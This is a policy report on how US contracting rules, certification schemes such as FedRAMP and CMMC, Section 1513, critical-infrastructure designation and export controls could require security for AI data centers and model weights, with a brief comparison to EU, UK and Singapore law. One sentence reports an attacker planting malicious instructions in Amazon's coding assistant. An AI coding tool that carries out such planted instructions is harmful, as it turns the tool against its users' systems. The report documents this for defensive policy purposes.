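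CAISSI is more at risk of losing staff than the rest of NIST. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reports that the White House planned to move three senior CAISSI officials under Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The officials' names are not public, so it is unclear whether the data center project would lose anyone.

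ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that the center still lacked a permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. However, NIST's list of the center's news includes the October practices for AI incidents and a draft guideline open for comment until February 2027. Critics told the Associated Press they feared the White House might alter or mute the center's findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and money.

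Both could be right. The White House can get the Defense Department, NSA and Homeland Security to cooperate much more easily than NIST can, and a president set the 2013 deadline. The danger is greater if officials close to the president also decide what the text requires. Leaving the drafting to the Computer Security Division, as IAPS suggests, would keep it somewhat separate from the White House.

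### Who else could lead?

| Candidate | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | Can put the standard into its contracts | Would probably write it for military needs |
| NSA | Knows the most about foreign attackers | Secrecy, and distrust since 2013 |
| CISA | Already works with companies in many sectors | Less experience of writing detailed technical standards |
| White House task force | Can direct several agencies at once | No standards staff, and could disappear with a new president |
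| Industry body | Knows the facilities and could move quickly | Members would write rules for themselves |
| SL5 Task Force | Already has a draft for the top level | No official authority |

The White House's Super Intelligence Force is the newest rival to NIST for leading this effort. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton leads the group, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). With that membership, it could settle disputes between departments and set a deadline, but it would be poorly suited to technical decisions such as how often to scan a server's firmware.

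NIST is still the best choice to write the text, mainly because each of the others lacks either outside trust or experience with standards. It can draw on existing work for the higher levels. At the July workshop, Jair Aguirre of RAND presented a standard for SL3, Thiergart presented the SL5 Task Force's overlay, and Tomlinson spoke about a framework for a data center security standard. NIST could build its baseline while testing which of RAND's and the task force's requirements work. NSA could contribute information about threats, and the Defense Department could try out early versions in its own facilities.

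### Proposals to strengthen CAISSI

Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would establish the center in law. The bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts the center could hire. An authorization only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

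The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a much larger plan. An expanded center called "CAISI+" would have 80 to 150 technical staff and cost $155 million to $275 million to set up, then $67 million to $155 million a year to run. It would warn the president directly about severe AI threats. The memo also asks the White House to study whether the government needs new powers, such as an incident reporting system backed by subpoenas.

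Most of that money would go toward testing models, but one part would help with data centers. The center would get its own isolated computing facility at SL5, perhaps with only 128 to 512 advanced chips, so it could examine developers' weights without making them easier to steal. The government would have to choose the shielding, buy the chips, vet the staff and find out how much the restrictions slow people down. NIST could then base its highest security level on that facility.

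Neither proposal would guarantee a data center standard. Of the bills Roll Call describes from the June session, one covers measuring data centers' energy and water use, but none would have NIST write security requirements for data centers. Congress could add that task to Obernolte's bill, with money for a dedicated team and a one-year deadline for the baseline.

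## How do government contracts turn voluntary guidance into a requirement?

Even with its own team and a deadline, NIST could only publish guidance that private companies are free to ignore. The government can give that guidance force by refusing to buy from companies that do not follow it. It has done so with SP 800-53 for cloud services and SP 800-171 for defense contractors. Independent assessors inspect the cloud services, but for most defense contractors the government relied for years on the companies' own reports, which were often wrong. In July 2026, the Defense Department suspended its plan to have outsiders check those reports.

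### From a NIST text to a penalty

A law or an OMB policy first sets out the protections that agencies must require from suppliers. Officials then write those requirements into the acquisition regulations. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) governs most federal purchases, and the Defense Department adds its own rules in the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS). These regulations specify which clauses contracting officers, who sign for the government, must put in which contracts. A company is bound by the clauses once it signs. Many clauses also require it to include the same terms in its subcontracts, a practice called flow-down. Someone must then check whether the company complies, and the government needs a penalty if it does not.

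| Step | Cloud services | Defense contractors |
|---|---|---|
| NIST text | SP 800-53 | SP 800-171, second revision |
| Law or policy | FISMA, a 2022 law on FedRAMP, and OMB policy | Federal rules on sensitive unclassified information |
| Contract term | Terms that agencies put in cloud contracts | DFARS clause 252.204-7012 |
| Subcontractors | The provider must account for outside services it depends on | Same clause, if they handle the protected information |
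| Assessment | Independent assessor, then regular checks | Mostly self-assessment |
| Penalty | Loss of federal customers; damages for false claims | Loss of the contract; damages for false claims |

An agency can sometimes write a NIST document directly into a single contract without a regulation. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* cites SP 800-161, the supply chain guidance, which agencies require only in particular purchases. A large AI contract could include data center requirements in the same way, long before a general rule was ready.

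Contracts can also hold companies to an old version of a standard. NIST published a third revision of SP 800-171 in May 2024, but the Defense Department still uses the second. A clause that cited a specific edition of an overlay for AI data centers could soon require companies to protect hardware they no longer use.

### FedRAMP

FedRAMP, GSA's program for clearing cloud services, began in 2011, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022.

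Suppose the Department of Agriculture wants an AI service that runs on a cloud company's servers, and rates the possible harm from a breach as moderate. The cloud company must implement FedRAMP's moderate baseline, which has 323 controls. That is 36 more than NIST's own moderate baseline, because FedRAMP adds some for cloud services. An independent assessor tests the controls and writes a report, and a department official reviews the results and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Other agencies can then reuse the same evidence. The company keeps scanning for vulnerabilities, reports what it finds, and has an assessor return every year.

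This gives the government much better evidence than a company's promise, and companies have a clear reason to cooperate because they cannot sell a service widely to agencies without approval. But the process has been slow and expensive, and FedRAMP cleared only a few hundred services in its first decade. In March 2025, GSA began a redesign called FedRAMP 20x, which replaces much of the written documentation with automated evidence. That August, GSA gave priority to AI chat services for federal workers.

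FedRAMP covers part of the AI data center. The assessor examines everything inside the service's "authorization boundary", which includes the servers, the administrators' accounts and the physical protection of the building. Model weights on those servers benefit too. The cluster where the developer trained the model is normally outside the boundary.

### SP 800-171 and the failure of self-reporting

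SP 800-171 lists 110 requirements for protecting controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is government information that is sensitive but not classified, such as technical drawings of a missile part. DFARS clause 252.204-7012 requires contractors that hold CUI to meet those requirements and to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. If a contractor stores CUI with a cloud company, the cloud service must offer protection equivalent to FedRAMP's moderate baseline.

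Contractors have had to meet the 110 requirements since 2017, but for eight years the government mostly took their word that they did, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank. The Defense Department's inspector general found in 2019 that contractors did not consistently follow the requirements, and in 2022 found violations at all 10 research contractors it reviewed. Ten companies are too few to estimate a rate for the whole industry, but the result suggests that a signed promise was not enough to ensure compliance.

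A company's reported compliance score can be far from its true score. The department scores contractors from 110, for full compliance, down to −203. The defense contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, a consultant it had hired told it that the true score was −142. MORSECORP did not correct the figure until June 2023, after receiving a government subpoena, and in March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million in a court settlement.

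The government brought that case under the False Claims Act, which lets it recover three times its losses, plus penalties, from a company that knowingly makes a false claim for payment. A whistleblower can start such a case and receive up to 30% of the money recovered. For a frontier developer, $4.6 million is trivial, but damages could reach $600 million if a court treated the full price of a $200 million contract as the government's loss.

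The threat works only if someone discovers the false report and the government pursues it. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* describes a steady run of cybersecurity settlements in 2025. Summit 7's *We Predicted 2026. Here’s What We Got Right (and Wrong) About CMMC* (2026), published before the July suspension, reported none yet for 2026. Summit 7, which sells compliance services to contractors, had heard of more than 100 pending cases and suspected that staff cuts at the Justice Department were partly responsible for the delay.

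The Act also depends on clear requirements. A prosecutor can prove that a company did not encrypt a drive, but would find it much harder to prove that a company knowingly failed to monitor its AI gateway "rigorously", the word in NIST's July draft.

### The CMMC certification scheme

The Defense Department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) because contractors' self-reporting was unreliable. It adds few new safeguards and mainly checks that contractors have the ones they were already required to have.

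The Defense Department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program has three levels. At Level 1, companies that hold only routine contract information assess themselves every year against 15 basic requirements. Level 2 covers controlled unclassified information (CUI) and the 110 requirements, and contractors with defense-related CUI were to need a third-party assessment every three years. At Level 3, government assessors would check 24 further requirements meant to protect against the most capable attackers, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report from GAO, Congress's audit office.

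Congress ordered the framework in December 2019 and gave the department until February 1, 2020 to develop it (Federal Register, 2024). The department issued an interim rule in September 2020. Contractors complained about cost and complexity, so the department announced a simpler version in November 2021 and finished the program's rules in October 2024. The first phase, which requires only self-assessments, took effect on November 10, 2025, nearly six years after the law.

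On July 13, 2026, the Department of War suspended the second phase of CMMC, which would have made third-party assessments a common condition of winning contracts from November 10, 2026. The department attributed the suspension to "prohibitive compliance costs" in its announcement, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026). The third and fourth phases, planned for 2027 and 2028, are also on hold, according to Washington Technology's *DOD suspends CMMC Phase 2, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review* (2026). A companion memo instructed contracting officers to remove third-party and Level 3 requirements from solicitations and, at the next suitable opportunity, from existing contracts, according to the law firm blog Byte Back (2026).

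The cost figures behind the decision are not directly comparable. The SBA (2026), the federal agency for small businesses, estimated total compliance costs, while CSIS reports the Defense Department's estimates for the assessment alone.

| Cost to a small company at Level 2 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Assessor's fee | About $31,000 |
| Whole assessment, including the company's own preparation | About $102,000 |
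| All compliance costs, with self-assessment | About $388,600 |
| All compliance costs, with a third-party assessor | About $593,800 |

The department left out the cost of new systems and security staff because contractors should have paid for those years earlier. By the SBA's figures, a company that switches from a third-party assessor to self-assessment saves about $205,000 but still has to spend nearly $389,000. The suspension therefore removes the inspection but leaves most of the expense, unless companies quietly do less, which the inspections were supposed to prevent.

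CMMC also had too few assessors. Late in 2025, it had 92 approved assessment organizations and 633 certified assessors. About 80,000 contractors need Level 2 certification, according to ExecutiveGov. Assessing them all every three years would require each organization to finish about 290 assessments a year, more than one every working day. According to Elevate Consult's *CMMC Town Hall Reveals Critical Level 2 Updates for Defense Contractors*, 896 companies had final certificates by February 2026, which is roughly 1% of the 80,000.

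Summit 7 disputes that there was a shortage. It expected 2,600 certificates by the end of 2026, a year earlier than the department had expected, and thought assessment capacity was growing faster than demand. But 2,600 is only about 3% of the contractors that need one, and many of the rest would have wanted an assessment as soon as the second phase began. A Defense Department audit also found weaknesses in how the program vetted assessors, according to *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting, heightening compliance risks*.

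The Defense Department received more than 1,100 responses when it asked for comments on CMMC, and over half supported a pause and some reform, its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, told a conference in September. Harper's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (2026) quotes Davies objecting that CMMC is a "point-in-time check" and does not address the computers that run production lines. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the reform task force outlined short- and medium-term steps in late October.

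Both of Davies's objections would apply to an AI data center. An operator might replace much of its hardware in the three years between assessments, and the cooling depends on industrial controls that SP 800-171 was not written to protect.

Cost, however, is mostly a problem for small companies. $593,800 would pay for about three hours of computing on the cluster in the earlier example, which has 100,000 accelerators at $2 an hour each. A certification scheme for frontier data centers would cover dozens of companies instead of 80,000, so it would need far fewer assessors. But each assessor would have to know about accelerators, firmware and fast internal networks, and few people do.

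### Rules for AI as of December 2026

Five sets of rules matter for government purchases of AI. Most apply to the service an agency buys and the government's data in it. Only section 1513 of the fiscal year 2026 defense authorization act was written with the theft of model weights in mind.

| Measure | Position | Does it reach the data center? |
|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP | In force | Yes, where the federal service runs, but not usually where the developer trains models |
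| DFARS 252.204-7012 | In force | Only systems that hold or protect the government's information |
| Section 1513 | Law since December 2025, but contractors have no duties until the department writes them into contracts | Potentially, including the building and the weights |
| GSA's AI clause | Revised proposal published in June 2026 | Mainly systems that process government data |
| OMB's AI purchasing memoranda | Issued in April and December 2025 | No, they concern the AI service |

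The existing defense clause does not cover model weights because of how CUI is defined. GAO notes that CUI excludes information in a company's own systems unless it came from an agency or the company created or held it for one. A developer's commercial model fits that exclusion, so a company could get the full score of 110 while leaving its best model's weights on a poorly protected server, provided the server held no CUI.

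Section 1513 closes this gap on paper. It requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework for the cybersecurity and physical security of AI that the department acquires. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), covers the system and "all associated components", including model weights, source code, training data and details of the methods behind it. The framework must address risks including insiders, counterfeit parts, tampering and theft. For the most capable systems, the strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that of national security systems. The Secretary must then amend DFARS, or take similar action, to require contractors to comply.

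The duty would apply to companies that develop, deploy, store or host such AI under an agreement with the department, which could include cloud companies as well as developers. But in an arrangement like the one in Abilene, the company that owns the building might have no defense contract, so the department would need a flow-down clause to reach it.

Readers could also disagree about which copies of a model the law covers. If the department buys access to a model that also serves the public, both services use the same weights. Someone who steals the commercial copy therefore gets the model the department uses, which is a reason to cover every copy. However, section 1513 says that requirements should be "narrowly tailored" to the technology each company handles, as far as practicable, and a company could argue that this limits them to the copy that serves the department. The law probably doesn't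 cover the company's next model while it is still in training and not yet sold to anyone.

The law sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rule, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?*. It required only a progress update to Congress by June 16, 2026, which the department did not have to publish. The department does not seem to have proposed a contract rule since then. If the rule took as long as CMMC did, the first requirements would appear in contracts in late 2031.

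Section 1513 also requires the department to build on existing schemes, including CMMC, as far as feasible. In July, the department suspended third-party certification, the most useful part of those schemes to build on. It could still create separate inspections for AI, and the small number of companies involved is a good reason to do so. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) covers a companion provision that requires a security policy for the department's own AI systems.

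Congress could speed this up through the annual defense authorization act. The bill for fiscal 2027 was still pending when Byte Back discussed the CMMC suspension in July. One sentence in the act could set a date for the framework, and another could clarify that it covers every copy of a model the department uses.

GSA's proposed clause would take effect sooner but do less for data centers. The first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), would have required contracting officers to include the clause in every contract for AI capabilities. GSA took the draft's definition of American AI systems from OMB's April 2025 memorandum, M-25-22, so the draft shows how OMB policy becomes contract language.

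In June, GSA replaced it with a version that applies when a large language model processes government data. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) report in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that its terms would pass down to the model's developer, operator, integrator and service providers, even those without a federal contract. A data center clause could copy this unusually broad coverage. But the GSA clause protects the government's data, so a developer could comply fully and still have its model weights stolen through a training cluster that has never held a government file.

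OMB's memoranda deal less directly with data centers. M-25-22 directs agencies to avoid dependence on one supplier, favor American AI, and stop vendors from using nonpublic government data to train public models without consent. The December 2025 memorandum, M-26-04, covers the political neutrality and truthfulness of language models' answers. OMB could add a data center security requirement to this policy without waiting for Congress, but a later administration could withdraw it just as easily.

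### The separate enclave

A company that wants a government contract can usually limit the requirements to a small part of its systems. SP 800-171 explicitly lets contractors do this by keeping controlled unclassified information (CUI) in an isolated environment, and CSIS lists a separate CUI environment among the costs of compliance. Amazon and Microsoft run separate cloud regions for government customers. Limiting the requirements is often sensible, since a company that makes both aircraft parts and furniture has no reason to protect its furniture designs from foreign espionage.

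Securing only the government's enclave protects model weights poorly, because a copy stolen from elsewhere is just as useful to a thief. Suppose a developer has 500,000 accelerators and puts 5,000 of them in a well-guarded government enclave, while many of the others run the same model for the public. A foreign intelligence service would look for the least secure place where the weights are stored, or target the next model on the training cluster, which the enclave does not protect.

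The enclave also makes more financial sense for the company. In the earlier example, the $300 million safeguard avoided only $100 million of the company's own losses, so a contract had to add more than $200 million in profit. If the same safeguard costs $3 million for the 1% of accelerators in the enclave, a $200 million contract that brings in $30 million in profit more than covers it.

| What the contract requires | Cost of the safeguard | Profit plus avoided losses | Result for the company |
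|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard in the enclave only | $3 million | $30 million | $27 million gain |
| Safeguard across the company | $300 million | $130 million | $170 million loss |

The first row assumes that the enclave does nothing to prevent thefts elsewhere. A company would accept the first contract and turn down the second. The size of the contract is realistic, since the Defense Department gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each in 2025.

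An enclave still has some value, because it protects the government's own data and its operators learn how to run shielded rooms, approve code and vet staff. A developer could later extend those practices to its other sites. But OMB's 2024 policy on FedRAMP warned against encouraging separate government versions of commercial cloud services, on the grounds that agencies using the main commercial products benefit from the companies' investment in them. The same reasoning applies to security, because the government's requirements also protect the public when both use the same facility.

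### Conditions for the whole company

The government could instead attach the requirement to the weights. A clause might require a developer to meet a stated level of protection for every copy of any model it sells to the government, wherever the copy is. The developer could no longer satisfy the clause with an enclave. It could still sell the government an old model and leave its best one unprotected, so the clause would also have to cover models above a certain size that are still in training.

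A broader condition would apply to the whole company. Congress set one in Section 889 of the 2019 defense authorization act, which bars agencies from contracting with companies that use certain Chinese telecommunications equipment, including Huawei's, as a substantial part of any system. The ban applies even if the company never uses the equipment for government work.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed a similar condition for AI. Godoy (2026) reports in *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* that developers would have to pass a government review of their frontier models before they could compete for contracts. The rule would cover companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing to train frontier models or earn at least $500 million a year from AI, which would spare small companies. The review would look for dangerous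 abilities such as hacking. In principle, the government could easily add a data center inspection to it.

Congress would have clearer legal authority than the president to impose such a condition. In 2021, President Biden ordered federal contractors to have their employees vaccinated against COVID-19. Several appeals courts refused to let the government enforce the order, finding that federal purchasing law probably did not give the president that much power over contractors. Data security is more closely related to what the government buys than vaccination was, but a company could still argue that the law does not let the president set security rules for a training cluster that does no government work.

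A company-wide condition also makes sellers more likely to refuse to sell to the government. Only a few companies make frontier models, so a single refusal might deprive the government of one of the best. But federal business seems to be worth more to developers than its direct revenue. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered agencies a year of service for $1, presumably to win users and influence. A developer willing to charge so little for access to the government may also accept some security costs, though probably not as much as $170 million.

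### More buyers with the same demand

Allied governments and large companies could make the condition worth accepting by requiring the same standard. Britain, Japan or Australia could require it in its own AI purchases. So could a bank that plans to send customers' records to a model, and it would not need an act of Congress. If each buyer brought in $30 million of profit that the developer could not otherwise earn, seven of them together would pass the $200 million threshold in the example.

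The buyers would need to share one standard and one certificate, because seven slightly different lists would multiply the cost and let a developer play the buyers off against one another. An ally would probably not accept inspections by American officials alone, or a rule that only American citizens could touch the hardware, so the standard would need assessors that every participating government trusts. Private buyers can each decide on their own to demand a public standard, but an agreement among competitors to boycott suppliers that do not meet it could be illegal under antitrust law.

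Individual buyers may prefer to leave it to others to demand that developers follow the standards. A bank cares more about its own records than about a developer's model weights, so a FedRAMP-style inspection of the servers that process those records may be enough. Governments have a stronger reason to insist on protection for the training cluster, so they would probably have to require it first.

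### Small suppliers, competition and unrelated aims

Data center requirements would affect more companies than the large developers that sign the contracts. CSIS reports that defense contractors have required small subcontractors that have no CUI to meet Level 2, because the contractors were unsure whether they might share some later. An AI developer might likewise require a firm that repairs chillers to meet the full data center standard. The government could limit this by basing each supplier's duties on its access. A repair firm whose staff work under escort and cannot connect a laptop needs few rules, while the company that maintains the server firmware needs many more.

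New companies may have to pay for compliance before they win any federal work. CSIS notes that this favors established contractors whose networks already comply, and suggests ten-year loans or grants. Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon already offer grants that can cover CMMC costs. A data center company's loan might have to cover changes to a building, so the government could instead award the contract first and set a deadline for full compliance. The facility should not hold sensitive model weights until it passes its compliance assessment.

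Section 1513 requires the Defense Department to weigh the security benefits of its rules against how much they would slow AI development. This could keep the department from imposing burdensome rules that add little security. It also gives companies grounds to oppose any safeguard that delays research, and the department cannot easily measure the benefit of preventing a theft.

Agencies also use purchasing rules for policies that have little to do with security. GSA's March draft would have given the government a license to use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose", according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). GSA dropped that license in June and added protections for trade secrets. But the revised clause still combines data protection with intellectual property and ethical AI development, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes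 Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). A developer that objects to the terms on how the government may use its model could refuse the whole contract, including the security requirements it would have accepted. Agencies could avoid this by putting data center security in a separate clause.

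## What could bind companies that do not sell to the government?

A company that never sells to the government can ignore these contract terms. Federal agencies control other things it may want, such as public land, approval for foreign investment and licenses to export chips. The president could also declare AI to be critical infrastructure. As of December 2026, none of this amounts to a general security requirement for AI data centers in the United States. European Union law already imposes security duties on data centers and on the developers of the most capable models, and Britain's Parliament is close to passing its own law.

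### What a critical infrastructure designation does

US law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that their loss would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. The federal government recognizes 16 critical infrastructure sectors, including energy, financial services and dams, but not AI.

Each sector has a lead agency, known as a sector risk management agency, which works with the sector's companies and tracks threats to them. Companies and officials discuss weaknesses confidentially in coordinating councils. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* also describes free government security services and centers that collect and share information about risks.

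Designating data centers as critical infrastructure does not give the lead agency power to set binding security rules, which has to come from another law. The British government, for example, designated data centers as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, but it still had to ask Parliament for a law that would impose duties on them.

The benefits of a designation would probably not change how much a company spends on security. Free scans and threat briefings worth a few million dollars a year would not cover the $200 million shortfall on the $300 million safeguard in the earlier example. But they could help the company use its existing budget better, for instance if it learns from a briefing that a foreign agency is targeting a certain server controller.

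### The August 2026 proposal

In *The Invisible Backbone*, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov ask the president to make AI a critical infrastructure sector through a national security memorandum. The sector would include model developers, data centers, makers of specialized chips, and the platforms that deliver AI to users. The memorandum would name a lead agency, tell intelligence agencies to assess threats to AI and share what they can, and identify the most important companies for extra attention. Kelly and Maksimov also expect the memorandum to bring the sector under CIRCIA, the incident reporting law.

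They use four tests that CISA proposed for deciding what counts as a sector.

| CISA's test | Kelly and Maksimov's argument | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Its parts serve a common function | They all exist mainly to build and run AI | A chip factory and a chatbot company face quite different threats |
| Disruption would be debilitating | Many other sectors depend on a handful of models | Some customers could switch to another model |
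| Existing rules do not manage the risks | No agency has enough authority over weight theft, poisoned data or distillation | A designation would not create that authority |
| Coordination would help | A company's protection stops at its own perimeter | CISA can already bring companies together |

One example is from July 2025, when an attacker put malicious instructions into an official version of Amazon's coding assistant. The tool had 964,000 installations, and only a syntax error stopped the instructions from running. Another is Iran's attack on Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026. Drones hit two facilities there, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026).

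Coordination would probably help most with the power supply. Kelly and Maksimov write that the substations and large transformers serving AI data centers are typically lightly guarded, and that a successful attack on one could take a data center offline for months. Most of these data centers have only short-term backup power. Neither NIST nor the data center's operator controls the substation, so a lead agency could help by bringing the operator and the utility together.

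Under the proposal, Congress would also direct CISA to form a task force to audit AI data centers' physical, cyber and personnel security and work with companies on enforceable standards. This could lead to binding rules, but a presidential memorandum could not create them alone, and Congress would have to decide who enforces them.

### Objections to a new sector

Agencies might spend a long time arguing over who leads. In CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, former Homeland Security official Matt Hayden predicted a turf war, since the Commerce and Treasury departments have taken larger roles in AI policy. Maksimov told CyberScoop that it made the most sense for CISA to lead because it already manages eight sectors and works across agencies.

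However, CISA is in a weak position to take on more work. It never replaced the chief AI officer who left in 2025, and it did not get initial access to Anthropic's Mythos model when other agencies did, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). The White House also left CISA out of its AI task force, Geller reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026).

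CISA is also placing less weight on sectors. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, said in March 2026 that the government should not stick rigidly to lead-agency designations, CyberScoop reported. GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure* describes a shift toward the "crown jewels", the systems whose loss would do the most damage. That approach could suit AI, because a few training clusters hold the most valuable model weights.

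Existing sectors are not a reliable model either. CSC 2.0 (2023), the successor to a cybersecurity commission that Congress created, judged lead agencies' performance "inconsistent at best and wholly deficient at worst". Bob Kolasky, a former CISA official, told CyberScoop that the 16 sectors were still "all over the place". He still expects AI companies and data center operators to receive a designation eventually.

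Companies may not need a new sector to share information. The administration ended the old council system in March 2025, which alarmed infrastructure operators, according to Smart Cities Dive. Its replacement, ANCHOR-CI, began in July 2026. CISA runs it and can set up councils for individual sectors, cross-sector threats, industries and regions. Hayden said the program also lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, warned that more councils could mean duplicate meetings for companies with few staff (FDD, 2026).

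In 2024, the government declined to make space a separate sector, partly because space systems were already part of so many others. Kelly and Maksimov's attempt to distinguish AI from this precedent is not very convincing. They reply that AI has distinctive weaknesses and no adequate regulator, but much of their own case is that finance, energy and government all depend on AI, which is close to the reason officials gave for leaving space out.

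A designation also raises civil liberties concerns. Boguslaw (2026) predicts in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* that it would help AI companies and law enforcement exchange information about Americans, and would serve largely to increase surveillance of the industry's critics. The prediction relies on unnamed sources, and outsiders would have trouble checking it because, according to CyberScoop, key ANCHOR-CI meetings are exempt from public transparency laws. A memorandum could limit sharing to technical details of attacks and exclude information about lawful protest.

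### Federal land

President Biden's Executive Order 14141 (January 14, 2025) offered federal sites to companies that wanted to build frontier AI data centers. In return, the companies had to follow standards for cyber, physical and supply chain security, including protection for model weights. NIST was to help identify those standards. This was the closest the United States came to a security requirement for private AI data centers, although it covered only companies that leased federal sites.

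President Trump revoked the order in July 2025. The replacement, Executive Order 14318, speeds up permits for large data centers and makes federal land available without requiring tenants to protect model weights. Agencies that lease land can still negotiate security terms, so the requirement could return in individual leases.

Whether companies would accept it depends on how much time the land saves. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that a year's delay costs more than $500 million. At that rate, a federal site that let a 100-megawatt data center open six months sooner might be worth about $250 million, enough to cover the $200 million shortfall in the earlier example. If companies could build just as quickly on private land, the government would have almost nothing to offer.

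### Export licenses and foreign investment

The Commerce Department can make security a condition of its export licenses for advanced AI chips. In January 2025, it issued a framework that let companies ship large numbers of chips abroad if their data centers met security requirements based partly on FedRAMP's high baseline. The framework also controlled exports of the most advanced closed model weights. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the department announced that it would rescind the framework.

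It has since attached conditions to individual deals. In November 2025, it approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to each of two companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, subject to security and reporting requirements. Such conditions are mainly meant to keep China from getting chips and computing power. They help protect model weights only if they also cover what runs on the chips, and they do not apply to companies that buy chips for use in the United States.

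Some rules do bind private data centers inside the United States, but their purpose is to limit foreign access. WilmerHale lists two besides export controls:

- **Foreign investment review.** The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can block an investment or require security measures before approving it. Some data centers near military sites also fall within its powers.
- **The Justice Department's Data Security Program.** It restricts deals that could give China and certain other countries access to Americans' sensitive data in bulk.

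The Data Security Program is a useful precedent for making voluntary NIST guidance binding on companies that sell nothing to the government. Under the program, a company may enter certain vendor, employment and investment agreements only if it meets security requirements that CISA based partly on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. However, the program protects data such as health and location records, so a developer could comply fully and still leave its model weights exposed.

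### Reporting under the 2023 AI order

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required disclosure instead of imposing conditions. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defense. Developers of the most powerful models had to tell the Commerce Department who held the model weights and how the weights were protected. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

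The threshold for clusters was a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second, or roughly 50,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, depending on the numerical precision. Today's largest clusters would easily exceed it.

The order required companies only to describe their security, so a developer could report weak protection and still comply. Even so, NIST could have learned from the reports what companies were already doing, which would have helped it write a baseline. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent quarterly reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

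California has since restored some disclosure requirements. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights and to follow their published plans, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The law makes some formerly voluntary promises enforceable, but the developers still write the plans.

### Access to models before release

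President Trump's June 2026 order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could get access to top AI models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, Lawfare published an analysis calling the result a de facto licensing system.

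Neither the access framework nor the action against Anthropic appears to set security requirements for data centers. The framework covers model testing, and the order's separate cybersecurity measures mainly address government systems and software vulnerabilities. The action against Anthropic concerned whether customers could use two models, not how the company should secure the servers that held them. The administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to The Information, so the framework could contain undisclosed security terms.

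The episode does show that the government can act quickly against a company even without a contract. The Commerce Department might try to require stronger protection of the weights as a condition of a future release. But a thief can copy a model months before its developer releases it, so a check at release would come late.

### Europe and Singapore

The EU's NIS2 directive requires companies that provide data center or cloud services to assess their risks and take "appropriate and proportionate" measures, including access controls, incident response and supply chain security. A 2024 regulation adds detailed requirements for these companies, including physical protection and checks on staff. Member states had until October 2024 to write NIS2 into national law, but 19 of the 27 had not fully done so by May 2025.

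Britain's version is the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025). The House of Commons sent it to the House of Lords in June 2026, according to MLex's *UK cyber bill document sets out proposed changes to NIS framework* (2026), and considered the Lords' amendments on November 24. On November 28, Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) still described it as proposed legislation. If the bill passes, the data center duties will take effect only after the government makes further regulations and writes codes of practice, according to the law firm Gowling WLG.

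Singapore's parliament passed a law in October 2026 that will require about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centers to have a license, according to *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (Lee, 2026).

| | EU (NIS2) | Britain (bill as introduced) | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main facilities covered | Commercial data centers run by medium or large companies | Data centers of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if only for the owner's use | Major data centers |
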